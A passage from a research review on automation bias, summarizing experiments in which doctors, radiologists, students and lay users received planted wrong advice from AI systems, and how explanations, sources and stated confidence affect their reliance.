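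Users might also check less when a system does more of the work, but experiments on this have had mixed results. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on a simulated aircraft. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. When the information was wrong, pilots made worse decisions with either aid than with none, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that something did not fit. Their decisions were worst with the aid that recommended a response.

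Manzey and colleagues did not find this pattern in their own first experiment, with 56 students. They compared an aid that only diagnosed faults, one that also listed what to do, and one that also did it. Signs of complacency and automation bias appeared with all three. In a third study, by Lorenz and colleagues in 2002, people with the most automated aid spent more time cross-checking than people with a less automated one. The most automated aid acted by itself unless the user stopped it within a fixed interval. Users of the other aid worked under different time pressure, so the extra checking may have come more from having time set aside for it than from the degree of automation.

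### The expert system as a persuasive source

The attention account assumes that users know how to check but neglect to do it. Research on persuasion starts with how users see the adviser. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998), 84 people evaluated advice attributed to either an expert system or a human adviser. They considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers, even though the arguments were the same. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and was written as if-then rules. Checking the answer seems less necessary when the problem looks easy.

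Communication researchers later named the underlying belief the machine heuristic. People assume that a machine follows fixed procedures and has no emotions or interests, so its output must be less biased than a person's. This is partly reasonable, since a program such as Mycin did apply the same rules to every patient. But the rules came from human specialists, and applying a wrong rule consistently does not make it less harmful.

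Dijkstra used the elaboration likelihood model to explain how such a belief could replace checking. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed this theory of persuasion in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. When people have both the motivation and the ability to do this, strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route. When motivation or ability is missing, people rely more on cues they can judge without following the arguments, such as whether the source seems to be an expert. This is the peripheral route.

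When a user cannot check an answer, ability matters more than motivation. A patient may care a great deal about a diagnosis but lack the medical knowledge to assess the reasoning behind it. Telling the patient to think harder would increase motivation but would not supply that knowledge.

One weakness of the theory is that Petty and Cacioppo define a strong argument as one that produces mostly favorable thoughts in people told to think about it. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe pointed out in 1990 that this makes one of the theory's main predictions hard to refute. If careful readers were no more persuaded by supposedly strong arguments than by weak ones, researchers could conclude that the arguments had not been strong. The definition also means that a false but plausible argument can count as strong, so careful reading may make a user more confident in wrong advice.

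In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) applied the theory to people who received wrong advice from an expert system. Of 71 participants, 36 agreed with the wrong advice every time. They reported less mental effort than the rest, remembered less when questioned afterwards and rated the cases as easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system.

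The recall scores are the best evidence for this conclusion because they do not depend on people's reports of their own effort. But participants sorted themselves into the two groups by how they answered, so the comparison cannot show whether people agreed because they made little effort or made little effort because they had already decided to agree. Sensible deference would also produce low effort and poor recall, since someone with good reason to rely on a specialist does not need to memorize the specialist's reasoning.

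The difficulty ratings fit that explanation less well. Someone who defers because a problem is beyond them should find it difficult, but these participants found the cases easier than the others did. They may have thought the problems were easy because accepting an answer was easy. This would fit an earlier result from Dijkstra and colleagues, in which a problem looked easier when an expert system had supposedly given rule-based advice on it.

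### When people prefer a human adviser

People do not seem to have a strong, general belief in computers over human advisers. *Credibility and Computing Technology*, a review from the end of the 1990s, found many writers who said that people were in awe of computers, but no solid evidence that people considered computers more credible than humans. The studies that had compared them directly found computers no more credible than human experts, and possibly less.

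This is more compatible with Dijkstra and colleagues than it seems. The review divides credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, which includes being unbiased. A person can think that a computer is less biased than a doctor but also knows less. According to the review, people also tend to find a computer more credible when they do not know the subject or have already failed at the task alone, and these people are the least able to check its answers.

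Later experiments on numerical advice had mixed results. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people, and they named this "algorithm appreciation". Dietvorst and colleagues had earlier documented the opposite, algorithm aversion.

The order of events explains much of the difference. Logg and colleagues' participants generally had no record of the algorithm's mistakes, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had just seen some. Similarly, the students in the life-support simulation started with high trust and lost much of it after one failure. But errors do not always have this effect. *Credibility and Computing Technology* describes a study in which drivers did not dismiss an in-car navigation system despite error rates as high as 30%. A driver can quickly discover a wrong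 direction and may have no better guide.

Whether people trust a machine more than a human also depends on who the human is. An online experiment in Germany in February 2024 asked 1,059 people to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Participants read the same accurate information, either from a chatbot called ChatAI or from a human scientist. On seven-point scales, they rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96). They also rated the scientist as more objective, the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts.

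People in that experiment who rated a source as objective also tended to rate it as trustworthy, so perceived objectivity may well matter even though the chatbot did not have the advantage. The association was so strong (standardized coefficient 0.85) that it may partly reflect a general liking for the source. Participants also only read a finished conversation and gave ratings. They made no decision, so they had no opportunity to follow or check the advice.

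In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured behavior and found the opposite ranking. Participants discussed reasoning questions with either a language model or a person, and adopted the model's position 83% of the time and the person's 65%. A record of right answers also helped the models more than it helped the people. But the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of the questions, so the result is compatible with people preferring a professor to a language model.

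A difference in expertise cannot explain every result. In Klingbeil and colleagues' trust game, advice labelled as coming from an AI had a significant effect, but a human expert's advice did not. How much people trust a machine's advice seems to depend heavily on the task and on the alternative to the machine, so a designer or regulator cannot assume that an AI label will raise or lower trust.

### Advice that is always wrong

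Jones and colleagues also tested whether people notice, over several conversations, that an assistant is unreliable. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic, probability and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. Hidden instructions determined which answer the model argued for. For each participant, the model was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth to measure how far this record affected the participant.

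When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted the position of a consistently right model 67% of the time and that of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they accepted the right model's position 38% of the time and the wrong model's 48% of the time, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when participants had evidence of mistakes, rather than building gradually as a model proved reliable.

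Talking with the models did little to help participants tell right advice from wrong. Models arguing for the truth were more persuasive than models arguing for false answers only when participants had been very confident to begin with. In the first experiment, a model that had been right four times and then argued for a false answer shifted participants' confidence about as much as models arguing for false answers did overall.

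This may reflect a lack of information more than poor judgment. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find difficult, and a separate group of 90 students got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. People who cannot tell whether their own first four answers were right have little basis for concluding that the model's were wrong. Relying heavily on the model at first would also be sensible for people whose experience with chatbots has mostly been good. The experiment shows how badly such reliance can go wrong, and that people can correct it when they learn the outcomes. People who take advice about health, law or money often get that feedback much too late or not at all.

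### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating its judgment as one's own. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a specific task for a reason, as when using a calculator, but still directs the reasoning. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave propose AI as a System 3, which can support either of them or replace both.

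Three experiments tested the idea with 1,372 participants, who gave 9,593 answers to questions from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a well-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

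People with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Surrender was more common among people who trusted AI more, and among those who scored lower on fluid intelligence and on need for cognition, the inclination to enjoy effortful thinking.

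Shaw and Nave treat the dependence of people's accuracy on the chatbot's accuracy as the signature of surrender. Sensible deference would leave the same signature. If p is the share of questions on which the chatbot is right, access to it raises average accuracy when

25 × p > 15 × (1 − p)

which holds whenever p is above 0.375. On these figures, and assuming that people would behave in the same way at other error rates, a chatbot that was right on only 40% of such questions would still help its users slightly. Higher confidence after a mistake also fits, because a person who believes that an adviser is usually right will feel surer after following it, whether or not it was right that time. People who reason less well alone also have more to gain from deferring.

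These results are better evidence of automation bias than those of Jones and colleagues because the questions were easy to check. Anyone who can add $1.10 and 10 cents can test the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem in a few seconds. Participants who accepted a wrong answer to a question like this could have found the error but did not. However, they may have decided that checking was not worth a few seconds of thought in an experiment where little was at stake.

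Two further experiments bear on that possibility. In one, participants worked under time pressure. Correct answers from the chatbot helped them withstand it, but wrong answers did not. In the other, participants received a reward for each right answer and were told after each question how they had done. If people had accepted wrong answers only because they cared too little about accuracy, the reward should have made them check more. Shaw and Nave report that rewards and feedback may have somewhat reduced surrender to the chatbot, but its wrong answers still lowered accuracy.

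Feedback may have had less effect here than in Jones and colleagues' study because the chatbot's record was mixed. People who learn that an assistant is always wrong can reject its next answer, but if it is only sometimes wrong, they can't use feedback on earlier questions to work out which new answers to reject.

Advice can also keep people from recognizing that they don't know an answer. Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test* describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research chose questions that an AI system was likely to get wrong. Participants could answer on their own, ask the AI or say "I don't know". Without the AI, they chose "I don't know" nearly half the time. With it, most accepted its suggestion instead, and their confidence rose sharply but their accuracy did not.

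In a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is better than "I don't know", so people may lose nothing by giving the AI's suggestion instead. Outside a quiz, admitting ignorance often leads people to look further. A patient who does not know whether two drugs are safe together may ask a pharmacist, but may see no reason to after accepting a chatbot's answer.

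## Whether expertise protects against wrong advice

A pharmacist who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together can check the answer against years of training. Researchers have tested whether such expertise protects people by deliberately giving wrong advice to doctors, nurses and students. In most of these experiments, professionals followed some of the wrong advice, which suggests that people don't accept it only because they cannot check it. The results differ widely on how much experience helps.

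### Physicians trained to evaluate AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

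Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The average probably understates the effect of a single error, since half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If the scores cover all six cases and the physicians given that set matched the other group on the three sound ones, they scored an average of about 28 points lower on the three flawed ones. Consulting the model was also optional, and only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

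However, no group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show that the errors left physicians worse off than working alone. Part of the difference between the groups reflects the benefit of correct recommendations. The trial also included no untrained physicians, so although twenty hours of training did not fully protect these doctors, it may have prevented a larger drop.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a way to help physicians notice errors. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families.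 This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light marked which recommendations physicians should doubt, unlike the general warning that Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested on medical students in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. But the improvement may have little to do with medical expertise, since a physician who distrusts a recommendation because of a red light is deferring to three other models. Qazi and colleagues tested the traffic light and the benchmark figure together, so their trial cannot show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything.

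### Medical students

Misleading advice can severely affect medical students, who know more than patients but have less experience than doctors. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomized 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanation, another saw correct AI-generated explanations, and the third saw explanations that were plausible but wrong.

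In a news report on the trial, Solan (2026) says that students answered correctly 21% of the time without an explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one. The option that the misleading explanation promoted made up 70% of the wrong answers in the misled group, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. Misled students therefore chose that option about 64% of the time (0.91 × 0.70), compared with about 20% for students without explanations (0.79 × 0.25).

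Deference alone cannot explain these results, because students who simply deferred would have followed correct explanations as readily as misleading ones. The correct explanations may have been less explicit about the answer, or the students may have known too little to use them. An accuracy of 21% is about what guessing would produce if each question had five options. On these questions, the students were closer to lay users than to doctors. Both kinds of explanation raised the students' average confidence from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. In the misled group, confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers.

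In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, by Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), a chatbot without planted errors helped more students than it harmed. After a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, 185 second-year students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted the chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who had done poorly at first gained the most. Both those who improved and those who got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than the unchanged group did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better.

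Supervision might teach students to make that distinction. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares Teng and colleagues' trial with a study by Xin and colleagues, which followed 372 senior students through a year of rotations. Those students used AI tools under experienced clinicians. Greater use predicted higher AI literacy scores, which in turn predicted higher critical thinking scores. Both scores were self-reported, and the study did not test whether the students had become better at catching errors.

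### Experienced readers of mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an earlier study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. They saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. When that category was wrong, the radiologists were much less accurate, even the most experienced ones.

The system was simulated, and it was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The first two columns of figures below are the study's results. The last two combine them to give overall accuracy at the study's 30% error rate and at a hypothetical 5% rate, assuming the radiologists would respond in the same way.

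| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Overall, 30% wrong | Overall, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |
| Always accepting the suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% | 95% |

When the system suggested a wrong category, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong in more than half of these cases. Across all cases, they were right slightly more often than someone who accepted every suggestion would have been.

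The simulation limits how well these figures apply to practice. With a more accurate system, wrong suggestions would do less damage in total because radiologists would see fewer of them, but each one might do more damage if a long run of good suggestions made radiologists less careful. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study had no comparison with radiologists working without AI. The 79.7% and 82.3% therefore do not measure unaided accuracy, and the fall from those figures includes the effect of losing correct advice.

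Radiologists may also look less carefully at images the system passes as normal. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of cases where the AI missed a cancer. The median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The attention account predicts this kind of omission error.

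Experts can be vulnerable to a system's errors and still do better with the system than without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial in the Swedish screening program with 105,934 participants. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The completed trial also found no sign that radiologists with AI support missed more cancers that then appeared between screening rounds.

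### Doctors and the public on skin conditions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between professionals and lay users. It reports one experiment with 623 members of the public and another with 153 primary care physicians. An image classifier supplied the diagnoses, and some participants also saw explanations written by the language model GPT-4V.

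Members of the public had to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the classifier was right on ten of them. Its help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but on the two images it got wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 to 21.1 percentage points, depending on the form of explanation.

The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made them resilient. But without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong predictions could not have lowered that accuracy much.

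The physicians also made limited use of correct advice. The classifier was right on about 79% of the images, but with its help the physicians' first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time. Many physicians seem to have added its suggestion to their list without putting it first. This might be sensible in a clinic, where any diagnosis on the list can still lead to a test, but it means that part of their apparent resilience to wrong advice came from relying too little on the classifier in general.

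Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' images to 320 medical students, so that both groups did the same task. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on images where the AI was right. The definition weakens this evidence, because it also fits a student who didn't defer to the AI but knew too little to diagnose the other images. The same problem affects the finding that deferential members of the public were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5%).

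The order of work mattered even for physicians. Among those who received language-model explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's prediction before making their own diagnosis. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas for less experienced users it may become part of the evidence that convinces them. A physician who has not yet formed an opinion may be partly in the same position as a less experienced user.

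Besides receiving wrong advice, lay users may fail to benefit from a language model's medical knowledge, as participants did in Bean and colleagues' trial. A doctor might have done better by knowing which symptoms to mention and recognizing the right diagnosis when it appeared, but the trial compared members of the public only with each other. Newer models have since replaced the ones it used.

### Resisting wrong advice by resisting all advice

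Some experienced professionals use correct advice and reject wrong advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* asked physicians and students to diagnose ear infections from images of the eardrum. The most experienced physicians were the most accurate without help, improved with the fictitious AI's suggestions and were not misled by its errors. The least experienced physicians gained the most overall.

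Other experts resist wrong advice mainly because they seldom follow any advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a web-based experiment in which 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions with advice from an AI system. The experiment measured both adoption of right advice and resistance to wrong advice, and found that the dermatologists relied little on the system overall. Dermatologists who rarely change their minds are hard to mislead, but they also gain little from right advice.

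Medical Economics reports that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. This aversion can lead to worse decisions when the system is good. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial in which physicians scored 76% on open-ended diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%.

A 2026 pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses), seems to show the opposite. The researchers recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel that relied on self-reported credentials. Each participant accepted or rejected 21 recommendations that the researchers had prepared with GPT-4, 11 of them deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of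 the right ones.

These participants accepted half of the wrong advice, but they could still tell good advice from bad fairly well. They rejected wrong recommendations about three times as often as right ones, compared with only 1.16 times as often for the high-school graduates whom Palod and colleagues studied. Choudhury and colleagues' participants accepted a right recommendation or rejected a wrong one in 66% of their decisions. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been correct in only 48%.

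The same behavior would do harm with a better system. If the recommendations were right 90% of the time and participants kept the same acceptance rates, they would succeed in about 80% of decisions, compared with 90% if they always accepted. They would probably accept more advice from a system with that record, but they would still need to be much more selective about what they rejected.

Küper's dermatologists and Choudhury's nurses also faced different situations, so a professional title is a poor guide to how well someone can check a particular piece of advice. The dermatologists were working in their own specialty and had an answer before they followed or rejected the advice. Nurses contribute to assessment and monitoring, but physicians usually make the diagnosis, and the nurses in the pilot were not asked for an answer before they saw the advice.

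Even knowledge of the right field does not always protect people from wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. The AI, an image-recognition network, was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback helped participants except when it was wrong. It also did not help students when there was an injury to find. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but each participant saw only three examinations, so the study had little chance of detecting a modest difference.

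OpenAI has superseded all of its models used in these experiments, from GPT-4 to ChatGPT-5.1. This matters less for the experiments with planted errors, because the researchers chose the errors. A newer model would mainly change how often professionals encounter errors and how much they expect them. It could also make the remaining errors harder to spot.

### Overriding systems in daily work

Outside the laboratory, professionals often have information that the system lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at a child-maltreatment hotline who decided which reports to investigate. An algorithm gave them a risk score for each case, but a fault made some of the scores wrong.

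Staff followed the algorithm's recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. The score was wrong because the system miscalculated a family's previous contact with child welfare services. As *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains, staff had access to the correct information in their own data systems. They could therefore make a sound decision without knowing that the score was wrong.

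That access probably matters as much as the staff's experience. A physician given a written case can rely only on the page and general knowledge, whereas the hotline staff could consult an independent record of what the algorithm had miscalculated. A second person also had to approve overrides at the hotline, which added a check but could discourage staff from attempting them. In other jobs, professionals may also consider their legal exposure before overriding a system. Because De-Arteaga and colleagues observed ordinary work, the cases with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that made staff more likely to disagree.

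Professionals at work miss some errors, even in familiar technology. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that computers wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. It reports that clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Clinicians can check this advice by looking at the trace themselves.

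*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports how AI assistance affected residents' diagnoses in a more typical mix of patients. The assistance led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and abandon a right one in 1.5%. They missed 100 fractures with the AI, compared with 129 without it. Although the residents were inexperienced, they gained more from the system's right advice than they lost from its mistakes.

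Regular use of a system could weaken the expertise that allows professionals to catch its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of doctors who began routinely using AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a randomized control group, so other changes may explain some of the decline. Students might never acquire the skill, a concern that Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) call "never-skilling" in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. They recommend that trainees state their own reasoning before seeing the AI's recommendation, which would give them practice in diagnosis and an independent answer to compare with the advice.

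## Explanations, sources and stated confidence

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, many add links to sources, and some state a confidence level. These additions can help a user without expertise catch a mistake, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing without making it any easier to check.

### What explanations and sources do to reliance

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Each person answered three questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up with its wrong answer in nine of those. When the response was right, they agreed with it in 33 of 34 cases.

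Participants then repeated the questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed only three of 47 answers, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Opening sources seemed more useful. One participant had accepted a calculation that used the wrong Go board size, and corrected it after checking a source.

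In the preregistered experiment that followed, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. They saw responses from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether a response included an explanation and whether it included links to three sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column combines these rates to give overall accuracy.

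| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers by about six percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. When answers came with both explanations and sources, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they came with neither. With neither, people agreed with wrong answers more than with right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

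Testing explanations with a model that is wrong half the time may understate how useful they are in practice. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have been 62.7% with answers alone, 69.2% with sources, 72.1% with explanations and 74.2% with both, compared with 90% if they had always accepted Theta's answer. Explanations would then help more than sources, but mainly because people would accept more of Theta's answers, right or wrong.

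Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% of participants who saw only an answer wrote a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% of those who also saw an explanation. Yet the explanations were weak evidence that an answer was right, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify both the right and the wrong answer to every question, and it had produced a plausible paragraph for each. Such a paragraph also doesn't necessarily describe how a model reached its answer, although nine of the 16 people in the think-aloud study took it as at least a partial account.

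Sources influenced people who never opened them. 189 of the 308 participants clicked no links. Afterwards, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers that came without sources. In this experiment, a lack of sources was a poor reason to reject an answer, because right and wrong answers were equally likely to have them.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, suggests why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to use it to check the AI's advice. Explanations should help only when they make checking much easier.

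Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so these participants could find the error by following it, without solving the maze.

In an experiment with 340 people, highlighting the AI's path through a maze reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. People could easily solve the small mazes without help, so the path saved them little work. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong exits than with a highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation.

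In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus for a correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. These participants could check the advice, and they did so more often when checking was easier or paid better.

Unlike a highlighted path, most of Theta's explanations did not contain everything a person needs to test the answer. To check a paragraph of population figures, a reader has to look the figures up, which takes about as much work as answering the question from scratch.

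Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. A reader could find this error with simple arithmetic. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not.

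This comparison is weaker than the one for sources because the contradictions arose by chance in the explanations for three questions, and people may have found those questions easier for other reasons. Even so, about seven in ten participants accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted.

How much an explanation persuades people also depends on how much they think they know. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), 529 people played a game about sharing restaurant bills with advice from an automated assistant. Explanations made people follow the advice more only if they had reported very little familiarity with such games, and these people had the least basis for judging the reasoning. But explanations also led to automation bias among people who reported more familiarity.

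### Stated confidence

A system can also display the probability that its answer is right. Salvador and Sundstrom (1994), in *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, trained people to diagnose faults in a network and then showed them diagnoses from an automated system, each with a probability. Participants could examine data on the network's performance before accepting or rejecting a diagnosis. When the displayed probability was higher, they examined less of the data and were more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

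It makes sense to check less when an error is less likely, because a check should be worth the effort. But this works only if the system's stated confidence is well calibrated. For example, it should be right in about 90% of the cases where it states 90% confidence. If a system is just as confident when it is wrong, its stated confidence draws attention away from the answers that most need checking.

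The confidence a model expresses in words can greatly affect how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people decided whether to rely on a model's answer to a trivia question or look the answer up themselves. They relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each may be based on only about 25 responses, but the difference between 4% and 96% is far too large to be chance.

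Because people respond so strongly to such phrases, it matters which answers a system attaches them to. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and says it is certain of 80 and not sure of 20. If the 20 doubtful answers are the 20 wrong ones, users who respond at the rates above will accept about 77 right answers and one wrong one. If it expresses doubt about 20 answers at random, they will accept about 62 right answers and 16 wrong ones.

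Expressions of doubt can improve decisions about health. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less. Their accuracy also rose, so they were not just rejecting answers indiscriminately.

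Expressing doubt in an answer might also encourage people to open its source. In a pilot study (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*), participants opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it did not. After opening a source, they accepted the answer 58% of the time when the source supported it and 16% of the time when the source was unrelated.

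The pilot had only six participants, and its figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that participants who didn't open the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of answers with a supporting one. Without opening the source, they should have had little way to know whether it supported the answer. The idea that doubt prompts checking is plausible, but it needs a much larger test.

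If a phrase appeared on every answer, users could not use it to decide which answers to check. It would work more like the fixed notice that a chatbot can make mistakes.

### Telling users where a system fails

Developers sometimes know which kinds of case their system handles badly, even if they cannot fix the problem. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether telling users helps. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone and some with a simulated AI. A third group had the AI and also saw a message for the ten cases out of 30 that were of a type it handled badly, such as that it was only 20% accurate on that type.

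People who saw these messages were significantly more accurate than people working alone in two of the three tasks, reviews and birds, but not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without the messages. Blanchard and colleagues summarize the experiment as showing that people checked errors better and relied on the AI more appropriately in all three tasks, which is a stronger claim than these results support. But each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

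Such messages are useful when they give people a reason to use an ability they already have. One of the AI's frequent errors was confusing red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. People could tell the two apart fairly well when working alone, did significantly worse with the AI's suggestions, and recovered when a message told them about this error.

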